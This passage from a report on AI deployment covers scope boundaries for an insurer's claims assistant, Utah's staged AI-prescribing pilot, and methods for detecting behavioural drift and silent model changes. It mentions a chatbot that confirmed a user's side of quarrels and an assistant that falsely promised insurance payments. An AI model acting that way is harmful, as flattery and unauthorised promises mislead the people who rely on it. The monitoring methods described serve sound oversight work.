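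Limits on the content of a conversation are harder to enforce than limits on a car's operating conditions. A car can measure its speed and the temperature, but the subject of a conversation has to be guessed, usually by another model, which will make mistakes. Suppose an insurer's assistant holds 50,000 conversations a month, and 1% of them fall outside the intended use. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 450 real cases and 990 false ones. More than two thirds of the customers it interrupts will have asked something within the intended use.

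Unlike the weather, people also respond to a boundary. A customer who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or reach the same subject in small steps, none of which looks like leaving the domain. Other conditions are hard to detect, such as whether the user is fourteen or is losing touch with reality. Stopping is also less often safe. A car that has pulled over is usually out of danger, but a chatbot that breaks off a conversation with a suicidal person may make things worse. Designers of language models therefore have to put as much care into the hand-over as into the answers.

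### An insurer's claims assistant

The home insurer might begin with a single sentence: "The assistant helps customers with their claims responsibly and does not make final decisions." Few people would object to this, but no one could test it. The table gives a testable version.

| Part of the boundary | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| Users | Only adults who have logged in and hold a home insurance policy can use the assistant. Staff cannot. |
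| Tasks | The assistant records reports of damage, lists missing documents, gives the status of a claim and quotes policy clauses word for word. |
| Forbidden decisions | It never states or implies that the insurer will pay, refuse or value a claim, and never accuses a customer of fraud. |
| Hand-over to a human | It connects the customer to an employee within two minutes if the customer mentions an injury, cannot live in the home, disputes a decision or asks for a person. |
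| Signs that use has moved outside | More than 2% of a month's conversations fit none of the tasks, a customer uploads medical records, or an employee's account appears in the logs. |

Suppose a customer comes home at night to a burst pipe and asks whether the insurer will pay for a hotel. Following the one-sentence version, the assistant replies that her policy includes alternative accommodation, so she can book. She spends €600. The policy excludes leaks in a home that has stood empty for more than 30 days, and she had been away for six weeks. One reviewer calls the reply helpful and another calls it a decision, and the one-sentence version does not settle their disagreement. Judged against the table, the reply fails twice, because the assistant implied that the insurer would pay and did not hand over a customer who could not live in her home.

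A correct answer can still be a failure if it falls outside the intended use. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) counts any advice beyond a feature's declared scope as a risk, even if it is technically right, and recommends testing whether the system refuses or redirects questions outside that scope. One example is a user asking for a diagnosis from an assistant that is meant to answer questions about the settings of a clinical research platform. For the insurer, sound advice on suing a plumber would also be outside the boundary.

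Testers can write hundreds of versions of the hotel question, with spelling mistakes, in several languages, or from a customer who insists that an employee has already agreed to pay. They count the forbidden replies. By the rule of three, 1,000 such conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of three in 1,000. If 2,000 customers a month ask about payment, the insurer could be making up to six false promises a month. It might honour them or add a filter that blocks statements about payment. With the one-sentence version, testers would have no failures to count, so the insurer could not make this choice.

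Some of the numbers in the table are arbitrary, especially the 2%. They are meant to prompt someone to investigate, and the insurer can adjust them once it has measured how much use falls outside the boundary. It also has to avoid undermining them. If it pays the team that runs the assistant a bonus for keeping hand-overs low, the hand-over rule will probably not last long.

### A boundary that loosens with evidence

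Unlike the insurer, Utah has set out beforehand what evidence will loosen the boundary in its pilot of AI prescribing, and by how much. On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions to adults in the state. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber for the pilot, which covers eight creams and other topical medicines but no pills. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment.

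The boundary includes what the state calls hard stops, where the software has to block the patient or pass the case to a human. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, these cover patients under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, severe acne, and anyone with a known reason not to take the drug. Human review then loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

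1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and approve it before it reaches the patient.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a hand-over to a human.

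Nolla must spend at least four weeks in the first stage and eight in the second. To advance, it needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires that the software has not missed any hard stops. The company must report any severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours and return to full human review.

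This is a much better design than a single approval, but the evidence it produces is limited. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. If none of the first 500 is, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That is probably acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for heart medicines. The 95% agreement requirement may also be easier to meet than it sounds, because physicians who see the software's choice first may approve prescriptions they would not have written themselves. Sampling in the last stage could miss a rare fault. If the software made the same mistake with 10 out of 1,000 patients in a month, a 10% sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time.

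The state learned about such thresholds from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state to protest that nobody had consulted it and to warn of risks to residents, as HealthDay recounts. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before this changed.

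The state later removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list and changed the condition for advancing. Doctronic could originally apply to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medicines. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of a harmless drug and ten of a dangerous one could have led to looser review of both.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own and that he doubts they can meet the standards required of humans. By contrast, KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's medical adviser would like to include patients from the age of 13 if the data are good. In Utah the state decides on such requests, whereas the provider of a general chatbot usually decides for itself whether to widen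 its product's intended use.

The method also depends on a closed task, in this case one condition, eight medicines and a standard set of questions. Five hundred good prescriptions for acne are therefore evidence about the next one, but a chatbot's good record in conversations about recipes is hardly evidence about how it will respond to someone going through a divorce.

### Narrow limits or wide ones

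Both valuable and harmful uses develop outside the intended use, and they often look alike at first. Many people began using ChatGPT for personal advice, which OpenAI had not prioritised. Some got help they could not have found elsewhere, and others ended up like the woman who had her side of a dozen quarrels confirmed.

One argument for wide limits is that a list of approved uses contains only what its writers could imagine, so a provider that enforced one strictly would never learn what else its system was good for. People whose requests are refused also still need help, and may turn to a less careful product or go without. In Utah, officials point to long waits and a shortage of health workers, and a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine. OpenAI adds an argument from autonomy in *Our approach to the Model Spec*,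 reasoning that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level.

Supporters of narrow limits can reply that nobody has tested uses outside the boundary, so users discover the problems without having agreed to be test subjects. Withdrawing a use is also harder once people depend on it, as Collingridge warned. The provider earns money from the additional use, while much of the harm falls on others.

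The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would cause greater harm or harm that is harder to undo, though it rules nothing out permanently. This approach seems right. It would leave a recipe assistant almost unrestricted and keep an assistant that denies insurance claims under close supervision. It is difficult to apply to a general chatbot, because a single conversation can move from recipes to an eating disorder.

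Utah's procedure also starts with an application, so Nolla had to describe its product and agree on limits before the first patient used it. People who discover a new use for a chatbot do not apply to anyone, so the provider can only notice the use after it has begun. The provider can then test and approve the use, block it or leave it alone. Leaving it alone needs no decision and has no immediate downside for the provider, so this will usually happen unless someone has the job of looking for new uses.

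## Detecting drift after release

Drift is a change over time in how people use a system, how the system behaves, or how much people rely on it. To detect drift, an organisation needs an earlier record of all three. It has to measure each one separately, because one can change while the others stay the same. For example, an assistant may answer every question exactly as it did in January, but by June people may be asking it different questions and no longer checking the answers.

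| Drift in | What to measure | Baseline | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outcomes on a fixed set of test requests | The approved version's outcomes, and how much they vary between two runs | More changes than a second run produces, or a change for the worse on a critical request |
| Use | The share and subjects of real requests outside the approved tasks | A sample from the time of approval | A rise beyond sampling error, or a new subject that could cause serious harm |
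| Reliance | How often people catch, correct or reject wrong output | The same people's record in their first weeks | A fall in the share of errors they catch |

### Running the same requests again

A regression set is a fixed collection of test prompts that an organisation reruns after every change to see which outputs differ. This includes changes to the system around the model, such as new documents for the assistant to consult, which Zhou lists among the causes of unstable behaviour.

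Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for such comparisons. Let $g_t(x)$ be the type of outcome that version $t$ of a system gives for request $x$, such as answering, declining, handing over to a person or authorising an action. The drift between two consecutive versions is

$$D(t, t+1) = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

the share of requests whose outcome type changes. Their paper is conceptual, so they have not tried the statistic on a working system.

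Suppose the home insurer has 2,000 test requests for its claims assistant. After an update, the outcome changes for 46 of them, so $D$ is 2.3%. That number means little by itself, because two runs of the same version can also differ. The insurer therefore runs the old version twice and finds different outcomes for 28 requests, or 1.4%.

If the update had no effect, the two counts would differ only by chance. The gap is 18, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{46+28} \approx 8.6$, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors wide. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. (This treats the counts as independent. If both comparisons use the same first run, the calculation is slightly too cautious.)

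The result is weak evidence of drift, since an insurer that applied a 5% significance threshold to 20 harmless updates a year would expect one false alarm. The best estimate of the extra change is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.7. For 50,000 conversations a month, that is about 30 to nearly 900 changed outcomes, if the test requests resemble real ones.

The insurer would learn more from reading the 46 requests than from counting them. If the update had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose 34 requests moved from a hand-over to an answer, and 12 moved the other way. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 600 tries. The assistant would now be answering customers it used to pass to an employee, which is a good reason to hold back the update. If the split were reversed, the insurer might only need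 more staff. Abbas and colleagues likewise treat a change in outcome as a reason to inspect the request, since an update can also improve things.

The statistic cannot detect a change in content if the outcome type stays the same. If the old version answers the hotel question by quoting the policy clause and the new one tells the customer to book, both replies count as answers and $D$ does not change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring whether answers are correct. Ordinary software can check whether a quoted clause matches the policy word for word, but spotting an implied promise takes a person or another model.

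They also recommend testing each update on a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, but it becomes outdated, and a team that sees the same 2,000 requests after every update will tend to fit the system to them.

### Noticing changes that nobody announced

The insurer can test an update only if it knows about it, and providers do not always announce changes. In the best-known early study of the problem, in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the code itself had not necessarily become worse.

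*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites these figures as a change "without any version change". That is a mistake, because the 2023 study explicitly compared different versions, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) makes clear. The study showed how much two versions can differ but did not show that a supposedly fixed version had changed.

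Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to look for that second kind of change. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the reply. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log-probabilities. Most changes to a model affect all its weights, so they usually shift the log-probabilities even for this meaningless prompt.

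The numbers also vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore compare averages. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in two sets of replies, and the replies contain $n$ different tokens, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|.$$

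They used it to monitor 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models to other companies' software. Over more than four months, they queried each endpoint hourly while they were tracking it and compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm what had happened. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

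Accuracy was measured by testing whether each method could tell 290 altered copies of five small open models from the originals. Each accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
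| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is small and could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. The difference in cost is clear, and it determines whether anyone will run such checks every hour. Log-probability tracking could also detect smaller changes, down to a single step of further training.

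The main limit of methods that use log-probabilities is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by finding prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model makes one of them more frequent. The paper reports such prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method that needed only the text of replies.

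They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. A deployer that had tested only the smaller model would have been using one it had never tested.

These methods show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The cause might be a new model or just new hardware. They could also miss a new filter that blocks only medical questions, since it would not change the reply to the prompt "x". They work best as an alarm that prompts the deployer to run its regression set.

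### Gates for updates

A deployer also has to decide what to do when the regression set shows a problem, and Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for this. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements the model must meet in its application. It then sorts its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each prompt several times. A "compatibility gate" compares the results in each category with the contract. If any category falls short, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The deployer can rewrite its prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback before testing again.

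In their example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. Scoring these categories separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. The insurer can take most of its contract from the boundary statement, and would need a separate category for false promises of payment.

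In a small trial done by hand, they gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the public web interface, three to five times each. The models' database and login code stayed stable, but their formatting of structured data changed more, and one model answered in JavaScript instead of Python. One function passed every test on one day and failed a test the next, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain it just as well.

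They also admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and small test sets make this a serious weakness. Suppose a category has 50 prompts and the gate requires more than 95% to pass, so at most two may fail. The gate would block a system with a true pass rate of 97% about 19% of the time, and let through one with a true rate of 90% about 11% of the time. Running more prompts reduces both errors but makes each update more expensive to test.

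Tests can block a model update only if the deployer controls when the update arrives. The deployer has that control if it uses a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, and the provider keeps that snapshot available. If the deployer uses an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version, customers may be using the new model before testing starts. A failed test can then only prompt a switch to a fallback, which the deployer needs to have prepared in advance.

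### When the requests change

The insurer's boundary statement calls for action when more than 2% of a month's conversations fit none of the approved tasks. Suppose employees read a random sample of 1,000 conversations in March and find 20 outside the tasks. In September they find 60.

The share has risen from 2% to 6%. If the true share had not changed, two such samples would typically differ by about 0.9 percentage points. The observed rise is more than four times that, and chance would produce a rise this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The 95% interval for the rise is 2.3 to 5.7 points, or roughly 1,100 to 2,900 additional conversations a month. A rise from 20 sampled conversations to 25 would cross the 2% line but would be well within sampling error.

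The comparison holds only if the insurer counts the same way both times. An automatic detector that wrongly flags 2% of conversations would flag about 20 in 1,000 even if none were out of scope. If an update to the detector raised that rate to 6%, it would flag about 60, and the insurer would see the same rise with no change in use. The insurer can avoid this error by running the same version of the detector on both samples and having people check some of the results.

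A gradual rise can go undetected, just as a series of small updates can. If the share climbed evenly from 2% to 6% over a year, it would rise by about a third of a point each month, less than half the difference that chance usually produces between two monthly samples. The insurer therefore has to use the sample from the time of approval as its baseline, and should replace that sample only when it approves a new use.

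The count does not show why use changed. After a storm, customers may ask about fallen trees for a few weeks and then stop, so the insurer should also compare the count with the one from the same season a year earlier. If 35 of the 60 conversations are about suing builders, an update may have made the assistant more willing to discuss lawsuits, leading customers to ask further questions. If the new version answers lawsuit questions in the regression set that the old version declined, the change in its behaviour probably caused at least part of the change in use.

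### When people stop checking

Reliance is the hardest of the three to measure, because logs record what people typed and clicked but not how carefully they read. Possible measures include how often people accept output without editing it, how often they override it, and how long their sessions last. Each can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

Session length is a weak signal of drift. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by Anthropic of Claude Code, its programming agent, whose longest stretches of independent work grew steadily. The article's possible explanations include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. New users let the agent act without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users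 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, so they may have learned when to pay attention rather than become less careful.

Unedited acceptance has somewhat better support as a sign of overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People who let more errors through copied and pasted more, often whole sections, and skipped reading the task first. Those who caught more errors tended to edit the text after pasting it. Participants were mostly students, and the session lasted about an hour and a half.

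Even a good record of how often people accept a system's output does not show what rate should cause concern. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) explains that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate and judge it against whether the output was right. One sign of over-reliance is that people accept suggestions more often than the system is correct. If staff accept 95% of a tool's draft letters and 98% of the drafts are good, the acceptance rate looks healthy, but staff could still be accepting every bad draft.

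*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that overrides, where a person rejects the system's output in favour of their own, often cannot be counted because production systems do not link what the AI proposed to what the person then did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, describes a laboratory measure that counts how often people change an initial decision after seeing the AI's advice. Most products cannot use this measure because they do not collect an initial decision.

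*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of their work people hand over to AI. The researchers record a person's keystrokes and screen, divide the task into $n$ steps, and have a model estimate the $m$ steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is $(m-n)/m$, the share of steps saved. They tested it by giving 40 freelance programmers either one hour or four hours to complete a task, since earlier research shows that people rely on tools more under time pressure. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four, a significant difference, but self-reported mental effort hardly differed.

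The share of AI-written code that people kept was nearly three times as high under time pressure (0.152 compared with 0.052), but this difference was not significant either ($p = 0.072$). With 40 people, the lack of significance is weak evidence against the measure. High scores also did not always mean harm. In general, programmers who offloaded more understood their code less well, but one group with high scores used the tool to learn and understood their code well.

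Both experiments lasted hours, so they don't show whether any of these measures would track one person's growing reliance over months. Few employers could justify recording every keystroke to find out. Planting errors in drafts measures the outcome more directly, but detecting a change takes many errors. If staff catch 90 of 100 planted errors in January and 70 of 100 in July, the decline is clear, but a drop from 18 of 20 to 14 of 20 could easily be chance. Before each letter goes out, the employer also has to remove every planted error that staff missed.

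### Telling drift from ordinary variation

All three kinds of measurement need a baseline that includes normal variation, which can be large. Williams and colleagues found that in ChatGPT, the misbehaviour rate for the median category changed more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, though system-prompt updates may explain part of this. The largest changes were bigger between releases.

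A provider that checks only at releases would miss many changes between them. One that compares the week before a release with the week after could also blame the new model for an ordinary fluctuation. Comparing the week after with the spread over many earlier weeks is safer, and log-probability tracking does this on a smaller scale. Live rates can also change because people use the model differently, even if its behaviour stays the same. A regression set avoids this problem by keeping the requests fixed, and Deployment Simulation does the same with real requests.

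Frequent testing produces many false alarms. A provider that tests 20 categories every week at the 5% level would expect about 52 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that partly solves this problem. Auditors can check results as they accumulate without raising the rate of false alarms, and can set a tolerance below which a change does not count. In trials on toxic language and translation, the test needed hundreds of prompts to detect a shift.

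Detecting a change is usually easier than judging whether it is for the worse, because judging it requires knowing the correct answer. Rao and colleagues report that people who monitor AI systems lack reliable answers to check against, and cite research finding that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. The correct answer can also change. If the insurer rewrites its policy on water damage, a reply that was right in May is wrong in June, even though neither the assistant nor the customers have changed. Someone has to update the regression set whenever the policy changes, or correct replies will fail the test.

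Some organisations have no baseline. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established one before release, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. An organisation that did not record a system's behaviour when approving it may be unable to do so later, because the provider may have withdrawn that version.

People can also game thresholds. The workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to meet it. The insurer's team could bring out-of-scope use back under 2% by defining the tasks more loosely, or lower $D$ by dropping requests with unstable outcomes from the regression set. Staff who know that their employer tracks unedited drafts can change a comma in each one. An insurer can make gaming harder by keeping part of the regression set secret from the team that runs the assistant,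 and by giving someone outside that team the power to change definitions and thresholds.

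## Tracing what changed, when and for whom

A failed regression test or a customer's complaint shows that something is wrong with a system, but rarely what caused it. Suppose the home insurer's claims assistant starts promising payments, the insurer rewrites the system prompt, and the promises stop. The rewrite may have worked, but the provider may also have replaced the model that week, or fewer customers may have asked about payment because the storm season ended. If the insurer cannot tell these explanations apart, it does not know whether the promises will return with the next update or which customers it has to contact.

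Change traceability means being able to link an observed behaviour or harm to the exact version and change that produced it. This is easiest for a single bad reply. The woman who consulted a chatbot about her sister for months would probably have talked to several versions, so an investigator would need to know which version wrote each reply.

Such records can also help establish cause, which ordinary usage logs do not settle. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes how providers often test an update by giving it to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old version. If the provider records who received which version, it can compare the two groups' later conversations, much as researchers do in a trial.

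### What a change record contains

Changes can happen in every part of an AI system, and each part needs its own kind of identifier.

| Layer | Example of a change | Identifier to record | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, or storing the weights at lower numerical precision | Snapshot, host and precision | Call the old snapshot, until the provider retires it |
| System prompt | A new sentence of instructions | Version number of the full text | Restore the old text |
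| Filters | A lower threshold for blocking a reply | Filter version and thresholds | Restore the old settings |
| Retrieval | New documents for the assistant to consult | Dated copy of the documents and search settings | Restore the old copy |
| Tools | Permission to send messages | List of tools and permissions | Withdraw the permission, though sent messages stay sent |
| Routing | A cheaper model for short questions | The rules, and the model that wrote each reply | Restore the old rules |
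| Interface | Removal of a warning | Version of the app or website | Put the warning back, though users may have stopped expecting it |

Every entry also needs the date and time, the reason for the change, the tests that staff ran, the name of the person who approved it and the users it reached. Anyone who later proposes undoing the change will need the reason to work out which earlier problems would return. The test results show whether anyone looked for this failure.

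Staff can easily forget to record which users a change affected, because they tend to assume that it reaches everybody at once. Chishti and colleagues describe three faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, although nothing had changed in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. One fault misrouted up to 16% of requests. The model's name was the same for customers with good and bad replies, so only a record of each request's route could have shown which customers were affected.

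CERRE adds organisational changes to the list, such as new arrangements for human oversight. If the insurer closes its hand-over desk at 10 p.m., a customer with a burst pipe at 11 p.m. gets worse service even though the software hasn't changed.

### A trace for the claims assistant

On 12 June a customer with a flooded kitchen asked the insurer's assistant whether she could claim for a hotel, and it replied that the insurer would pay. The insurer refused the claim, and on 22 June she complained. The assistant had handled the same question correctly in a regression test on 1 June. The change record lists three changes between the test and her conversation:

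- On 3 June the insurer moved to a newer snapshot of the model.
- On 6 June it added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to answer directly, because customers had found it evasive.
- On 10 June the marketing team added a brochure to the documents the assistant consults. It promises customers "somewhere to sleep" if they cannot stay at home.

The insurer rebuilds the assistant as it stood on 1, 3, 6 and 10 June. It gives each version the logged conversation up to the customer's question and the policy details the assistant had at the time. Because the model's output is partly random, the insurer collects 200 replies from each version. Employees find no promises of payment in the replies from the 1 June version, one from 3 June, two from 6 June and 58 from 10 June.

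The jump came with the brochure, but comparing one reply from each version would probably not have revealed it, because the 10 June version answered correctly 71% of the time.

Each version also contains all the earlier changes, so the brochure might do harm only when combined with the new snapshot or the new sentence. To check, the insurer adds the brochure to the 1 June version and gets 54 promises in 200 replies, so the brochure is enough by itself. If the count had dropped to nearly zero, the insurer would have had to test the brochure with each of the other two changes.

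Removing the brochure returns the assistant to its 6 June version, which still made two false promises in 200 replies. That is too few to attribute to any one change, but the insurer allows none, so it also adds a filter that blocks statements about payment.

The insurer can then use the record to find other affected customers. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, so it held about 20,000 between 10 and 22 June. If the log shows that it consulted the brochure in 310 of them, employees can read those in a few days and write to everyone who received a promise.

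All this depends on the provider keeping the old snapshot available. If the insurer had called the model through an alias, the provider could have replaced the model on 3 June without the insurer noticing, and nobody could have rebuilt the 1 June version. The insurer could still have tested the current model with and without the brochure, which would have solved this case. But if the new model had been the cause, the insurer could only have suspected it after ruling out other causes. Chishti and colleagues point out that a deployer in this position cannot tell new weights from a new safety policy, a change in the servers or randomness.

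### From the tested model to the one in use

A deployer can record only the identifiers that its provider discloses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what providers disclose and whether outsiders can check it. It defines a silent change as one that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

Nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) were scored on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and released versions. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI earned the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere earned 22, but two of the 37 points did not apply to it because it has no comparable chatbot, so its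 percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.9% against 62.2%).

One author did all the scoring. The other then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries from public documents and API responses, supported each score, but did not rescore the companies. Nobody knows how closely two independent raters would have agreed, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little. Meta's score is less certain than the others because its API was available only in preview or through a waiting list for part of the study.

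The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can fix on | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 |
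| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall borrow the term *chain of custody* from criminal evidence, where police record who held an item between the crime scene and the court. For AI, the chain should connect the model that answers a request to the safety report that describes it and the policy that governs it. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies.

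OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the scores apply to the version a customer used.

Anthropic was the only company that named the tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as only partly meeting the criterion. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, but some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it does not describe the product. Even with this disclosure, outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match the tested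 ones.

Abraham and Bucknall note that the scorecard measures only what outsiders can see, so a zero does not mean that a company swaps its models in secret. Log-probability tracking also found no suspected changes at OpenAI's endpoints. Still, a deployer that has to defend a decision in court would want more than the provider's assurance.

### One name, ten releases

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over the next 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall, ten documented releases ran under that name. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, so a customer could work out which release had answered a request if it had logged the date, but not if it had logged only the name. Anyone who tested the assistant only in the first month was relying on results for a model that had since been replaced.

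Like DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic offer aliases whose underlying model changes over time. Google states that an auto-updated alias for its Gemini models always points to the latest stable version. Aliases suit customers who want improvements without any work, but they are a poor choice for an assistant that was approved after a detailed review.

Replicate, a company that hosts models, is a counterexample. It identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a short string calculated from the deployment's files. Changing any part of the files changes the string. Customers can still call older versions by their hashes, so an evaluator who notes the hash during a test can later check that the files have not changed. The evaluator still needs some trust that Replicate runs the files the hash identifies. But Replicate's practice shows that fixed, checkable versions are practical in a commercial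 service, at least for a host.

A model's name is also not enough if several hosts offer it. Abraham and Bucknall assessed seven hosts against four criteria written for them, and six of the seven met three. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision it uses to run each model, which can affect the replies. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service. A deployer that moves to another host should therefore record the move as a change and run its regression set, even if the model's name stays the same.

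The gap is widest for consumer chatbots. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which model snapshot its chatbot was running. Most reported cases of delusion and self-harm involve chatbots, so an outside investigator may have a complete transcript and still not know which model produced the responses.

### Which changes should trigger a duty

Laws and voluntary codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change. Abraham and Bucknall object that these words rarely come with a threshold anyone could measure, and they propose three triggers in their place:

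- **Capability.** The provider repeats its full safety evaluation if a change shifts the model's abilities beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have before. The change could also reopen the question of who counts as the provider under the EU's AI Act.
- **Drift.** The provider updates its documentation if replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold.
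- **Component.** The provider logs and discloses, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing or tools.

The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because engineers know when they have edited a system prompt and don't have to measure anything. But it could produce so many notices that readers would miss the important ones. The drift trigger covers unintended changes, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests. The drift and capability triggers both need thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave for others to set. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to tune their models to the test prompts, as the insurer's team might with its regression set.

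Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

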